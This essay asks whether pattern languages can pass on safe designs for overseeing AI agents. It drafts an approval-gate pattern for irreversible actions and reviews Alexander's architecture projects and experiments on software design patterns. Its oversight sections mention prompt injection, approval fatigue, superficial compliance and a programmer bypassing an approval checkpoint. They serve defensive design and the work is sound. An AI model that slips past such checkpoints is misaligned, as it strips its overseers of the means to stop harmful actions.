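# Can pattern languages pass on safe designs for systems in which people and AI work together?

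## What is a pattern language, and what would one for overseeing AI agents contain?

A pattern language is a connected set of written solutions to recurring design problems. The architect Christopher Alexander coined the term for buildings and towns. *A Pattern Language* (Alexander, Ishikawa and colleagues, 1977) sets out 253 such solutions, from the distribution of towns across a region to the details of a single room. Programmers adopted the form in the late 1980s and interface designers in the 1990s, and engineers now publish patterns for AI agents. People in each field have hoped that those without an expert's experience could build well from what experts had written down. Gamma, Helm and colleagues wrote in *Design Patterns*, the paper that introduced the best-known software collection, that patterns help a novice perform more like an expert.

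### The parts of a pattern

A pattern is one entry in a pattern language. By the 1977 definition, each pattern describes a problem that occurs over and over, then gives "the core of the solution" so that a builder can use it a million times without ever building the same thing twice. The entry specifies only the few relationships that solve the problem, and the builder decides the rest to suit the site. According to *Pattern Languages in HCI* (Dearden and Finlay, 2006), most writers on software and interface design have settled on a drier definition, a structured description of an invariant solution to a recurrent problem in context.

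Every entry in the 1977 book follows the same order, which Kerievsky (1999) lays out for later authors in *The Patterns Template*. An opening paragraph gives the context by naming the larger patterns that the entry's pattern helps to complete. A bold headline states the problem, and a long body gives the evidence and the range of forms a solution can take. The solution comes next, always written as an instruction. A last paragraph names the smaller patterns that fill out the entry's pattern.

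Software writers also made forces, the competing demands that a solution has to balance, an explicit part of each pattern. Alexander's team had left them in the body of the entry, and one programmer complained about this in the discussion under *Alexandrian Form*, a wiki page on the layout. In *A Pattern Language for Pattern Writing*, Meszaros and Doble made forces mandatory, along with name, context, problem and solution. They reasoned that a solution resolves some forces at the expense of others, and that the context decides which ones matter most. A reader who knows the forces can therefore tell when the solution no longer fits.

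Many authors also list the consequences of applying the pattern, including the new problems it creates, and its known uses, which are existing systems where it appears. By a common convention, which Appleton calls the "rule of three" in *Patterns and Software*, a solution is called a pattern only after someone has found it in at least three systems. Meeting this rule shows that the solution recurs, not that it works, a distinction Appleton also makes. Dearden and Finlay add that many interface patterns record common practice, which may or may not be good practice. Mehaffy (2023), in *Patterns of Growth*, quotes a statement by Alexander's team that all 253 of their patterns are hypotheses, tentative and open to revision.

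### Guidelines, checklists, standards and code

A guideline such as "Ask for confirmation before irreversible actions" describes a desirable property but not how to achieve it. Microsoft publishes guidelines of this kind for AI products. According to its *Design patterns* page, each guideline can be implemented in several ways, and product teams struggled to choose between them. Microsoft therefore added patterns, which describe a problem, a solution, when and how to use the solution, and common pitfalls.

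The distinction between patterns and guidelines is less sharp than enthusiasts for patterns claim. Dearden and Finlay examined the claimed differences one by one and found that guidelines also give reasons, sometimes list exceptions, and occasionally refer to one another. But they found that guidelines did not state a specific problem and usually used imaginary examples, while patterns used examples from working systems.

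As a checklist item, the advice becomes a yes-or-no question: does the agent ask for confirmation? That is a useful reminder for someone who already knows what a good confirmation looks like, but it leaves out that the agent asks two hundred times a day and that nobody reads the questions any more. A standard may use the same words as a guideline and differ only in its formal authority. Dearden and Finlay point out that much of ISO 9241, the standard that interface designers use most, consists of guidelines.

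A pattern also differs from a reusable component, such as a confirmation dialog in a code library. Gamma and colleagues describe a pattern as a blueprint that can be realised in several ways, something less than an application or a library. Programmers can run code as it stands, but they have to implement a pattern afresh each time. This matters for safety because test results for a component give at least some information about the next product that includes it. Two teams can follow the same pattern and build confirmation prompts that have little in common, so test results for one may not apply to the other.

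Pattern catalogues and pattern languages differ in how their entries are linked. A catalogue is a collection whose entries a designer may use singly, with few or no links between them, and Gamma and colleagues call theirs a catalogue. In a pattern language, using one entry leads to the others that complete or support it. Dearden and Finlay illustrate this with Alexander's STREET CAFÉ, which begins with the patterns that give a café its setting, such as SMALL PUBLIC SQUARES, and ends with those that help to make one, such as OPENING TO THE STREET and DIFFERENT CHAIRS. In a passage that *Pattern Language Cont’d* reproduces, Alexander describes the links as "almost as much a part of the language as the patterns themselves". The links are also hard to write. Dearden and Finlay cite two software authors who predicted in 1995 that catalogues would bring benefits sooner, because comprehensive languages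 were so hard to produce.

### An entry for overseeing agents

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions, such as running commands or sending messages, rather than only answering. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that a mistake in a conversation often remains text, but the same mistake in live software can become a deleted file or an unintended transfer. Human oversight means the arrangements that let a person understand, check, correct or stop what an AI system does. In a human-in-the-loop design, the system cannot complete certain steps until a person has acted.

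People cannot act on every step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats approval of each action as impossible once agents carry out long chains of them, and recommends human decisions at defined points, matched to the risk and reversibility of the action. Where to put those points is a problem that every builder of agents meets, with good reasons pulling both ways, and so it suits the pattern form well. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, include an entry on it, "Approval Gate", among 28 named patterns. With their material and that of several other authors, a full entry might read like this:

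> **Ask a person before an irreversible action.** *Context.* An agent is working in someone's live files or accounts. Most of its steps are harmless, but a few are permanent. A person who understands the task can be reached while the agent runs. *Problem.* The agent may misread the task or follow an instruction that an outsider has planted in a document (prompt injection), and the damage may be permanent before anyone notices. *Forces.* Each question interrupts the work and uses up some of the person's attention, but each question left out lets an unchecked action through. After many harmless questions, people begin to approve by reflex (approval fatigue), so more questions can mean less protection. The agent can propose a deletion in a second, while a person may need ten minutes to judge it. *Solution.* Before the agent starts, sort its possible actions by how hard they are to undo and how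 much damage they could do. Block those that nobody should be able to approve casually. Let the harmless ones run. Hold everything else until a person answers, using software that the agent cannot bypass. Ask before the first consequential change, and show its exact effect and the alternatives that remain. *Consequences.* A person can stop a mistake in time, but work waits when that person is away. A harmful action misclassified as harmless still goes through unseen, and so does harm that builds up from steps that are each harmless. Someone has to update the sorting as the agent gains new tools. *Known uses.* Magentic-UI, an interface for supervising agents, and Claude Code, a coding agent, use this pattern. *Links.* First apply "Limit permissions" and "Show the plan first". Use "Make actions reversible" to reduce the number of questions, and "Hand over when uncertain" where a yes or no is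 not enough.

The three-way sorting comes from Huang and Zhou, who apply rules that deny, then rules that allow, and leave the rest to a person. The advice on what to show comes from *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), which objects that a vague confirmation hands the work of checking back to the user without the evidence to do it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes the same problem in terms of computer security. A "confused deputy" is a program that an outsider tricks into misusing authority it legitimately holds. A person who answers "allow this action?" without seeing what authority they are lending is in the same position.

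Unlike a one-line guideline, the context paragraph specifies where the pattern applies. It excludes agents that run overnight while everyone is asleep, which need a different solution. It also allows for differences between fields. *Building the Web for Agents* (2025) notes that an online bank will probably need a different approval process from a static news article.

Of the known uses, *Magentic-UI* (2025) documents its mechanism in the most detail. Developers label each type of action as always irreversible (uploading a file), never irreversible (scrolling a page) or maybe irreversible (clicking a button). Actions of the first type always go to the user, and those of the second never do. For the third, a language model judges whether the user needs to see the action, so the safeguard is only as reliable as that model's judgement. Two known uses fall short of the rule of three, but the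 pattern almost certainly recurs, since *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes points at which a person can approve, correct or redirect the agent as a feature of most production systems. How well people judge such prompts is a separate empirical question.

### What the links add

Suppose an office manager asks an agent to free up space on a shared drive, and the agent finds 400 folders to delete. A builder who has read only the entry above will build an agent that asks either 400 separate questions or one question about all 400 folders, and the manager is unlikely to catch an error either way.

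With "Show the plan first", the agent states its rule before the manager has to decide. If the rule is to delete every folder that nobody has opened for five years, the manager may remember that the signed contracts are in one of them. Correcting the rule at that point saves many corrections later. Chen and colleagues list such a preview among five practical means of overseeing an agent while it runs. The others are confirmation of single steps, ways to interrupt or take over, explanations of proposed actions, and a preference for reversible actions.

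That last preference is the main idea of "Make actions reversible". If the agent moves the folders to a recycle bin that empties after thirty days, only emptying the bin is permanent. The agent can then ask one question instead of 400, and the manager's colleagues have a month to notice if something they need is gone.

"Limit permissions" covers cases where people answer the agent's question wrongly or the agent never asks. An agent whose account cannot open the payroll drive cannot delete payroll records, even if the manager approves the deletion. However, technical access is a poor guide to what the user wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) draws on practitioners' accounts to recommend that tools separate what an agent is technically able to do from what the user intended. *When Agents Act Unwatched* gives the example that access to a shared calendar does not imply authority to cancel another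 person's meeting.

Some folders will belong to another department, and the agent may have no basis for a proposal. Under the pattern "Hand over when uncertain", the builder makes the agent stop in such cases and pass the decision to a person, who may do something that was not among the agent's options. *Externalization in LLM Agents* describes similar triggers for sensitive data, irreversible operations and confidence below a threshold.

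The links record how the entries depend on each other, because the problem that one entry leaves unsolved becomes the context of the next. A plain list could hold the same five pieces of advice, but it would not record that reversible actions reduce the load on the approval prompt, or that the plan has to come before the prompt if it is to inform the answer. Huang and Zhou come close to recording such a link in one place. Their template has a problem, a solution and trade-offs, with no section for related patterns, but their entry on containing damage, "Blast Radius Control", opens with the harm an agent may cause "even with approval gates". Chen and colleagues argue on security grounds that safeguards depend on each other in this way. They say that controls act at different stages of a system's life, that a flat checklist cannot capture the differences, and that the literature does not support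 any single defence as sufficient. The drawback of links is that a builder who came for one prompt now has five entries to read.

### Two outcomes, and what would count as each

Knowledge transfer here means that designers who lack safety expertise build measurably safer systems because they used the patterns. To test for it, researchers could give builders without a safety background the same agent to design, some with the catalogue and some without, and run the finished agents on tasks into which testers have inserted harmful, irreversible actions. Knowledge has transferred if fewer of those actions go through in the catalogue group, or if people there catch and repair more of the damage, without spending too much time and attention. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) proposes much the same measures for oversight in general: detection, quality of intervention, time, mental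 load and recovery, and not merely the presence of "an approval widget". Neither praise from the builders nor a larger number of patterns in their designs would count as evidence of transfer. The comparison group is needed to show that the patterns caused the improvement, since people who choose to read a safety catalogue may already be careful.

Superficial compliance means that a safeguard is visibly in place but its protective effect is weak, absent or unmeasured. In the clearest case, an agent's documentation would cite the entry and its screen would show the prompt, but users in a test would approve planted harmful actions about as often as harmless ones. Compliance can also be superficial because of timing. If an agent asks after it has committed an irreversible action, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* classes the exchange as notification rather than control. *Authorization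 Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* applies a similar test to Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires that people be able to oversee, intervene in and interrupt a high-risk system. A consent screen that appears only before the work begins does not let anyone intervene in the work or interrupt it.

A prompt that nobody has tested may still be a good one, but compliance is superficial when the builder presents that prompt as evidence of safety. A test could then show whether the prompt is good.

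The same catalogue could lead some users to make their agents safer and others only to claim that they had. A small team with no security specialist might read the forces described in an entry, notice that its agent deletes files permanently, and switch to a recycle bin. A supplier filling in a customer's questionnaire might take only the name of the same entry, add a dialog box and answer "yes". A trial with volunteers who want to learn would detect the first kind of use but not the second.

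## How did pattern languages fare in architecture, where they began?

Christopher Alexander wanted ordinary people to design the places where they live and work. He believed that villagers in traditional societies had built well because they shared rules about streets, courtyards and doors, and that industrial societies had lost these rules. His team wrote the 253 patterns in *A Pattern Language* (1977) to replace them. Dawes and Ostwald (2017), in *Christopher Alexander’s A Pattern Language*, treat the book as the practical part of a trilogy. *The Timeless Way of Building* sets out the theory that good places share a single objective quality, which Alexander declined to name. *The Oregon Experiment* describes how an institution could build by patterns.

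A family building a house would begin with the patterns for the site and garden, go on to the rooms, and end with window seats and trim. Pattern 105, SOUTH FACING OUTDOORS, is a typical example of the reasoning. The problem is that people, except in deserts, use open space only when it is sunny. The evidence given is a survey of one block of Webster Street in Berkeley, California, where 18 of 20 residents said they used only the sunny part of their yards. Those whose back yards were in the shadow of the house kept junk there and sat out at the front, beside the pavement. The pattern's instruction is therefore to put the building to the north of its outdoor space, so that the space gets the sun.

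The authors gave this entry two asterisks, their highest rating. It means they believed they had found a true invariant, a feature common to every good solution of the problem. One asterisk means they had made progress but expected somebody to improve on the answer, and none means they were sure other solutions existed. The ratings show how confident the authors were but not how much evidence they had, which for this entry was twenty people on one street. Mehaffy calls the pattern an egregious case of inflexibility because it is wrong for half the planet, since south of the equator the sun stands in the north. A builder in Chile who copies only the instruction will put the garden in the shade, but one who has read the problem can see that the aim is sunlight and reverse the instruction.

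### Many readers, few of them architects

Commentators often call *A Pattern Language* the most widely read architectural treatise ever. Dawes and Ostwald cite seven works in support of this, one of them by Alexander, but no sales figures. In *Christopher Alexander's pattern language*, Bhatt (2010) reports that building contractors and do-it-yourself homeowners widely accepted the patterns, while academics frequently rejected them as deterministic and authoritarian. Mehaffy counted some 24,800 papers in Google Scholar that include Alexander's name, but according to Dawes and Ostwald, most scholars who cite the book only acknowledge that it exists. William Saunders, the editor of *Harvard Design Magazine*, wrote that in the architecture schools he knew it was "as if this book did not exist". Mehaffy opens his appeal to architects in *Horizons of Pattern Languages* with this remark.

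Part of the explanation is that Alexander insulted the people he needed. The book's cover said it would entirely replace existing ideas and practices, and in a 1990 letter to an architecture magazine he accused architects of "perpetuating a gigantic scam". Mehaffy quotes a more practical objection from Andrés Duany, a founder of the New Urbanist movement who sympathised with Alexander in many ways. Duany objected that Alexander's methods made no concessions to the existing, interlocking procedures for approving, financing and constructing buildings, and he did not think there was time to dismantle those procedures.

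Duany's objection also helps to explain why homeowners used the book. A homeowner who wants a window seat can read the entry and build one, but a university or a housing agency has budgets, committees and donors to deal with. Alexander tried his patterns on both kinds of institution.

### The University of Oregon

By 1970 the University of Oregon had been through several master plans that were soon out of date. The 1962 plan had put new buildings on a pioneer cemetery. The university hired Alexander's practice, the Center for Environmental Structure, and planners adopted its proposal in 1973, according to the University of Oregon's *Campus Planning*. The students and staff who would use a building would design it with help from architects, and most projects would be small. To find out when a pattern was wrong, the plan relied on two yearly exercises, which Bryant (1994) describes in *Alexander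 Visits the Oregon Experiment*. At a public hearing, anyone could propose a new pattern or a change to an old one, based on stated observations and experiments. In a "diagnosis", the planners would poll people on how they felt about nearly every part of the campus.

The first reports were good. Rain, a magazine published in Oregon, reported that the campus planners regarded the experiment as "proven". They had little evidence. *45 Years of Patterns at the University of Oregon* (2018) dates the first real products of the approach to the late 1970s, after which a recession nearly stopped construction.

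When Bryant looked at the campus in 1994, the hearings and diagnoses had lapsed, which planners blamed on a lack of resources. Most people on campus had never heard of the experiment. The highest user committee could only advise the university's president, and the administration had exempted a research park from the process. Bryant was an ally of Alexander's who had lobbied for his return, and his tone is furious. He accuses the administration of superficial compliance, saying it kept the vocabulary of user design while making the decisions itself.

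Chris Ramey, who directed the university's planning for years, gave a much more favourable account in a talk reported in *45 Years of Patterns at the University of Oregon*. He judged the buildings that came out of the process uniformly better than those of the 1950s to 1970s. His favourite was an education building from 2009, whose architects took a pattern called "hearth" literally and put a fireplace in the lounge. Students from other departments now compete for seats beside it.

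The two men's accounts conflict over the library. Its users had complained about confusing additions and corridors, and they wrote two patterns of their own for the 1990s extension, "one building" and "no maps needed". In the finished extension, Bryant found a windowless hallway like "the inside of a submarine in pastels". He thought Alexander's plan would have ruled out the design if anyone had followed it. Nobody seems to have counted how many visitors got lost before and after the extension was built, which would have shown whether it met at least the second pattern.

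Alexander came back in 1991 to design student housing on the site of cheap wartime apartments. The university put tenants of the condemned apartments into his user group. They wanted the cheapest construction, hoping it would keep rents low. Alexander wanted buildings that would last a century and cost future students little once the loan was paid off. The university, which had set the price and chosen the site, let the two sides argue and then dismissed him. Patterns could help the group decide where to put a porch, but the dispute was over who would pay and who would have to leave.

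The patterns themselves have lasted. A version of the plan reproduced in *University of Oregon Campus Plan* (2007) limits campus buildings to perhaps 100,000 square feet and three or four storeys, with exceptions for libraries and recreation centres. The university's 2025 plan reaffirms all six principles of the experiment, although under the principle of incremental growth, development now occurs "in large and small pieces". Ramey attributed the pressure for such changes to the state legislature's preference for funding large buildings and to big gifts that arrive unannounced. Bryant adds in *The Oregon Experiment at Fifty* that the president can declare a project important enough to skip the open process.

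### The houses in Mexicali

In 1975 the Autonomous University of Baja California invited Alexander to help with a housing shortage in Mexicali, a desert city on the US border. A state workers' institute provided land and loans for thirty houses. Alexander's team and five families built the first five, at about 40,000 pesos (then $3,500) each. The other 25 were never built. According to The Border Chronicle's *The Mexicali Experimental Project*, the institute found the houses too slow to build. Ruesjas (1997), in *The Mexicali Experimental Project*, blames a change of national government that ended the funding.

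Ruesjas went to Mexicali in 1996 and interviewed the residents, and later Alexander. Her most telling material concerns the pattern COMMON LAND, for which each family had given up part of its plot to make a shared court in the middle. A sixth family had objected and left the project. For the first few years people gathered in the court to talk. Then they fell out over one household's children, who should water the plants, and strangers who slept there at night. About three years after the houses were finished, one family built a brick wall three metres high, and the others fenced off their own plots.

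Because the patterns depended on one another, one bad choice undid several good ones. Three of the five front doors had opened towards the court, so those families had to move them, and kitchens and living rooms moved too. Alexander's team had shaped the houses using WINGS OF LIGHT, which requires wings "never more than 25 feet wide" so that daylight reaches the rooms, but two bedrooms now had a brick wall one metre from the window.

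Accounts differ on how much of this the families chose. Alexander told Ruesjas that the families controlled the layout completely. Students who had helped them said that the team selected the patterns beforehand and that the families could only adjust them. One resident remembered the shared court as a pattern that came with the design and said "we had to adjust to it". Another could not picture a room from lines on the ground and told the students to do it their own way, since they knew best. Local custom favoured a fenced plot with a terrace facing the street. In the interview, Alexander at first defended the court, saying that families in the region often build around shared land. He later conceded that his team had used whatever patterns it could "patch together" and asked the families whether these were about right, and that finding the real local patterns would have taken months.

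Much about the houses was good. All five families still lived in them after twenty years, and residents said the buildings had survived three earthquakes intact. One man said he would want another house just like his. The Border Chronicle found all five houses standing in 2025, some still occupied by their original families.

Mexicali is discouraging, though, as a test of whether people without training absorb expertise from patterns. Alexander had hoped that the residents would go on using the pattern language when they altered their homes. They made many alterations without it, following the habits of the neighbourhood and hiring local masons. Some of the results were dark. One family built a bedroom inside its living room, with no window to the outside. Ruesjas credits the original design sessions with teaching the residents to recognise what they needed, which is a real gain but a smaller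 one than Alexander wanted. The project involved only five families and had no comparison group, so it does not support stronger conclusions.

### Twenty-eight criticisms

Dawes and Ostwald collected 28 criticisms of Alexander's theory and sorted them into three tiers. Four concern its underlying ideas, fifteen the way he developed and documented it, and nine the results of using it.

Critics also charge pattern languages with determinism, meaning that the patterns dictate the outcome. Jean-Pierre Protzen, a colleague of Alexander's at Berkeley, argued that nobody who stays within the language can produce a design radically different from another user's. Dawes and Ostwald grant that Alexander partly intended this, since he wanted to prevent radical buildings. His best defence is in the 1977 preface, where he and his co-authors call their work "one possible pattern language" and invite readers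 to revise it. Mehaffy argues that the invitation failed for accidental reasons: the book became a classic, so readers treated a first draft as final, and its copyright has kept later authors from reissuing improved versions of the original patterns. The preface defends the content of the patterns better than the method. Alexander also held that every healthy society has a pattern language, so readers were free to write different patterns but not to prefer another way of designing.

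Alexander's tone made matters worse. He put disagreement down to brainwashing or "mass psychosis", and Dawes and Ostwald observe that even the books look like bibles. Bhatt, who argues for a more balanced view of Alexander, replies that his commanding manner resembles that of a self-help book and gives amateurs confidence. If so, the same tone may have attracted the homeowners and driven off the architects. Bhatt's reply doesn't settle whose taste prevails. In Mexicali, Alexander experimented for two weeks with the colour of a cornice that his clients and staff would have left white. The critic Kim Dovey concluded that such insistence on detail leaves residents dependent on "a different kind of aesthetic expert".

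Other critics complain of cultural narrowness, because Alexander drew his examples of good building almost entirely from medieval Europe and his own work. He could answer that the method, properly used, begins with local life. Before designing houses in Lima, he and four colleagues lived with Peruvian families for several weeks, and he told Ruesjas that the project had done "incredibly well" culturally. But Geoffrey Broadbent, a reviewer quoted by Dawes and Ostwald, described the Lima bedrooms that followed the pattern BED ALCOVE as "stuffy, claustrophobic little cells", and reported that residents preferred the airier bedrooms of the shanties. Even after weeks of fieldwork, the designers still needed to check the finished rooms.

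The criticism that matters most for later pattern languages is that the evidence for individual patterns was superficial and selective. Alexander replied that science means working out how something works, and that footnotes and formats are only its outward signs. Dawes and Ostwald find his claim to science tenable if the patterns are hypotheses, as the preface describes them, but object that his scientific vocabulary makes guesses look like results. Alexander also wrote that a pattern contains only what nobody can avoid "if you really want to solve the problem", so a defender can always dismiss a counterexample by saying that it did not really solve the problem.

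There have been very few tests of patterns. Dawes and Ostwald name a 1987 study by Stephen Kaplan and colleagues as the best-known attempt to evaluate a single pattern empirically, and they cite it for its advice to treat patterns as hypotheses rather than proven facts. Mehaffy and the programmer Ward Cunningham rewrote four of Alexander's patterns so that a designer could vary them as quantities, and built a calculator that predicts greenhouse gas emissions per person. Its predictions came within 17% of known values when they compared cities with their countries, within about 5% across American cities, and within about 8% across neighbourhoods of Austin, Texas. Their work shows that an author can state a pattern precisely enough to measure something, but it did not test whether people are better off in places that follow the pattern.

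A whole language is even harder to test. Some of the largest patterns would require a society to reorganise its economy first, and because the patterns depend on one another, a researcher may be unable to isolate one. Dawes and Ostwald count this difficulty as one of only two criticisms that apply to pattern languages in general. The other is that they are cumbersome to use. They trace the remaining 26 criticisms to Alexander's own convictions, which seems too lenient on other pattern languages. One of the 26 is that nobody has shown that places with more of the patterns are better. Dawes and Ostwald attribute this criticism to Alexander's peculiar idea of science, but it applies to any collection whose authors have not made such a comparison.

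### What Alexander came to think

Alexander eventually rejected the theory himself. According to Dawes and Ostwald, he felt that patterns had too little power to generate a good building and included too little about geometry. A designer can follow the patterns by giving a room a window seat, a low ceiling and light from two sides, and still get the proportions wrong. In *The Nature of Order*, published in four volumes in the early 2000s, he replaced patterns with "centres". A centre is any part of a place that stands out as a coherent whole, such as a doorway or a courtyard, and it grows stronger or weaker with the centres around it. The builder makes small changes and judges after each one whether the whole has improved.

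For example, when Alexander built prototype apartments for the student housing in Oregon, he decided the size and position of the windows on site, according to the view, the light and the effect on each room, and ended up with five types of window on one façade. He could not have got their positions from a written pattern. The newer theory is also much harder to hand on. Dawes and Ostwald remark that it drops most of the packaged advice that made the patterns attractive, and Michael Batty and Stephen Marshall, planning scholars quoted by Mehaffy, had trouble finding precise definitions in its thousands of pages.

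Alexander also had doubts about institutions. Bryant, paraphrasing from memory, says he compared the effort to revive the Oregon plan to "reviving a dead language". The plan's early advocates had left, and Alexander thought participation would work there only with a committed community and more evenly shared power.

Alexander had mixed views about the Mexicali project. In 1996 he told Ruesjas that from one point of view he had not given the families enough freedom, but also that he had let go of the houses "a little too much". The families had laid out the houses using the patterns he gave them, and some of the rooms were good and some were not. By then he thought that some things about those rooms "should have been solved by one person".

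## Did design patterns make software better?

Programmers took up patterns in the same years that Alexander was losing faith in them. Kent Beck and Ward Cunningham, who programmed in the language Smalltalk, were the first. In *Using Pattern Languages for Object-Oriented Programs* (1987), they adopted Alexander's argument that a building's future occupants know best what it needs, and concluded that "Computer users should write their own programs." They admitted that this sounds foolish, given how long architects and programmers train.

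Beck and Cunningham had already tried the idea on a small scale, with five patterns for designing windows on a screen: Window Per Task, Few Panes Per Window, Standard Panes, Short Menus, and Nouns and Verbs. The order mattered because each decision affects later ones. A designer first chose the program's windows, then divided each window into panes, and then chose the menus. Beck and Cunningham gave these patterns to a team of application specialists who had no detailed understanding of how Smalltalk produces its windows. After one day of practice, the team specified what the two men called "very reasonable interfaces". Beck and Cunningham judged the results themselves, and no other team tried the job without patterns, so the evidence is anecdotal. It is still encouraging, because people without an expert's training had used a linked set of patterns to design something for themselves. Beck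 and Cunningham expected to write 100 to 150 patterns for whole programs, and had finished about ten.

*Design Patterns*, the 1994 book that made software patterns famous, had different aims. It contains 23 patterns by Erich Gamma, Richard Helm, Ralph Johnson and John Vlissides. It sold 750 copies at the conference where it debuted, more than seven times the publisher's previous record for a technical book at such an event. Its readers are professional programmers, and the people who use the finished program have no part in designing it.

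The book's patterns are also more loosely linked than Alexander's. Each entry lists related patterns, but the book acknowledges in its closing chapter that it doesn't give an order in which to use them, as Alexander does. It also doesn't claim that its patterns will generate complete programs. This looseness is convenient for programmers and probably helped the book spread.

In his foreword to *Patterns of Software* (Gabriel, 1996), a programmer's collection of essays, Alexander recalls letters from strangers telling him that his name was a household word in software engineering. He had never heard of the kind of programming they were talking about. He mainly wanted to know, "Are the programs better?" He wrote that he could not judge code himself, but he had not yet seen evidence of improvement in an actual program.

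That October he spoke at OOPSLA, a large programming conference. In *The Origins of Pattern Theory* (Alexander, 1996), he granted that the pattern format was a good way to write down ideas so that programmers could discuss, share and modify them. His own team had also expected a pattern language to produce coherent designs. When they drafted one for a university campus, they had people produce trial designs with it and checked whether each campus held together as a whole. Many drafts of the language failed this test because the designs contained good ideas that did not fit together. Alexander asked the programmers whether they had ever tested a set of patterns this way, and said he had not heard of anyone doing so.

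Researchers soon began to run experiments on a narrower question, whether patterns make a finished program easier to change. They gave programmers a program to change and measured how long the change took and whether it was correct. This is a fair test of the 1994 book, since most of its patterns are meant to make later changes easier, but it does not show whether patterns help people design a good program in the first place.

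### What three of the patterns do

The patterns in the book are for object-oriented programs, which consist of "objects" that each combine data with the operations that work on it. Many of the patterns arrange objects so that a programmer can change one without changing the others.

The Observer pattern suits a program in which several parts have to react to the same event. Suppose a program receives share prices and shows them in two windows. In the simplest design, the code that receives the prices names both windows and updates each one. With Observer, that code keeps a list of windows and updates whatever is on the list, so a programmer can add a third window without changing that code. But someone reading the code can no longer see which windows it updates.

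The Decorator pattern adds optional features to an object by wrapping it in another object with the same operations. For instance, a programmer can encrypt the data on a communication channel by putting the channel inside a wrapper that encrypts everything before passing it on. A second wrapper can compress the data. The code for each feature stays in one place, and the programmer can combine features freely but has to put the wrappers in the right order.

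Abstract Factory is for programs that need matching sets of parts. A drawing program may need one kind of circle for a screen and another for a pen plotter. With this pattern, the drawing code requests a circle from a "factory" object, and the factory for the current device supplies the right kind. To support a new device, a programmer writes a new factory without changing the drawing code.

All three patterns make a program more complicated now so that it is easier to change later. If those changes never come, or if the next programmer cannot follow the design, the program is more complicated for no benefit.

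### Twenty-nine engineers in Munich

Prechelt, Unger and colleagues (2001) set out to measure this trade-off in *A Controlled Experiment in Maintenance*. In November 1997 they recruited 29 professional software engineers from one company in Munich. The engineers had about four years of experience on average, and roughly half already knew something about patterns. The researchers wrote four small programs, each in two versions that did the same thing. One version used patterns from the book, and the other had a simpler design with only the flexibility it needed.

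Each engineer changed two of the programs, one in each version, and then took a course on patterns that ran from one afternoon to the next morning. After the course, they changed the other two. They worked by hand on paper. They knew that the experiment was about the usefulness of patterns, but not that each program had a second version.

The most striking result came from the share-price program, which engineers had to change to show a second window. Before the course, those with the Observer version took 46.6 minutes on average, compared with 18.5 minutes for those with the simpler version. Both versions needed only a tiny change, so the engineers spent nearly all of this time understanding the program. After the course, the averages were 20 and 16.2 minutes, so about a day of teaching had removed most of the difference.

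The table gives the average times in minutes for the seven tasks with usable figures. It shows the times before and after the course where the course changed the comparison.

| Task | Pattern | Time with the pattern | Time with the simpler design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a second window of share prices | Observer | 46.6 before, 20 after | 18.5 before, 16.2 after |
| Allow windows to be added while the program runs | Observer | 15.3 | 21.4 |
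| Work out whether a logical formula is true | Visitor | 47.1 before, 42.4 after | 52.2 before, 29.5 after |
| Add error correction to a communication channel | Decorator | 28.8 | 46.2 |
| Create a channel with compression and encryption | Decorator | 6.4 | 3 |
| Support a pen plotter | Abstract Factory | 37.5 | 32 |
| Predict what a series of drawing commands produces | Composite | 13.6 | 17.2 |

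The Visitor pattern in the table takes an operation, such as printing, that applies to many kinds of object and puts all the code for it in one separate place. Composite lets a program treat a group of objects as a single object.

The errors on the Decorator tasks are more informative than the times. When engineers extended the channel by adding error correction, 13 of the 15 with the simpler design made a mistake, and nobody with the pattern did. The simpler design required changes at several points in the code, in the right sequence, while the pattern required one new wrapper. But when engineers had to use the code to create a channel with two features, six of the 14 with the pattern got it wrong, and nobody with the simpler design did. This time the engineers with the pattern had to work out the right order.

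Patterns clearly helped in only two of the nine tasks that Prechelt and colleagues set, although their abstract concludes that patterns had positive effects in most of them. The two were allowing new windows and adding error correction. In the first, the engineers with the pattern only had to realise that the program could already do what the task asked, and the researchers themselves call the comparison unfair. The pattern clearly slowed engineers down in three tasks: showing the second window, creating a channel, and, after the course, evaluating formulas. The plotter times were too close to show a clear difference, and the difference on the drawing question disappears if one unusually slow engineer is left out. The other two tasks are not in the table. The researchers dropped one because most participants had misunderstood the instructions, and the other, a short question about the communication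 channel, was inconclusive.

The paper's abstract lists more successes because the researchers count a tie as a win for the pattern. They reason that if the pattern takes no extra time, its flexibility is an added benefit. They also advise programmers to use the pattern when in doubt, because that flexibility helps when unexpected requirements appear, as they often do. This may well be good advice, but they say they deliberately left unexpected requirements out of the experiment, so their data can't support it.

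### The same programs, with different results

Vokáč, Tichy and colleagues (2004), in *A Controlled Experiment Comparing the Maintainability of Programs*, repeated the experiment in Norway under more realistic conditions. They paid 44 participants, 39 professionals from 11 companies and five students. The participants wrote and ran their changes on a computer, which saved a copy of their code every time they compiled it. The programs were almost identical to the ones in Munich, and Tichy, who had also worked on that experiment, taught the same course.

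The result for Observer reversed. In Munich, the group with the pattern had been 23% slower to add the second window, but in Norway, after the course, the pattern group took about half as long as the others. Before the course, the Norwegian pattern group was also slower, by 52%, but most of that gap came from one participant, who did not understand the Observer in the code and built a second one.

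Decorator did well again. Before the course it saved no time, but everyone who used it produced a correct solution, compared with nine of the 12 people who used the simpler design. After the course it also halved the time taken. Abstract Factory had little overall effect, and people who worked on that version after the course took 62% longer than those who did so before.

Participants did badly with the Visitor pattern. The code already contained two working examples, and the task was to write a third like them. Before the course, only three of 12 participants used the pattern, and the others put their changes directly into the objects that the Visitor was supposed to operate on. After the course, four of 10 used it and only one succeeded. Yet the participants had rated the course above four out of five, so their satisfaction was a poor guide to what they could do afterwards.

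The way people worked around the Visitor should worry anyone who wants to use patterns for safeguards. In a program that evaluates formulas, ignoring the pattern is harmless as long as the answer is right. But if the pattern is the approval checkpoint for an agent's irreversible actions, a later programmer who doesn't recognise it could add a new action in the most direct way and bypass the checkpoint. The agent would still work in ordinary use, so nobody would notice the gap until the new action did damage.

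Small samples probably explain some of the disagreement between Munich and Norway. Each comparison in Norway had about ten people per group, and the researchers had to discard five participants' data, four of them because they did not know the programming language well enough. Only five of the 20 predictions about time produced a statistically significant result. The two experiments also differed in several ways, including computer use, pay, and participants' initial knowledge of patterns.

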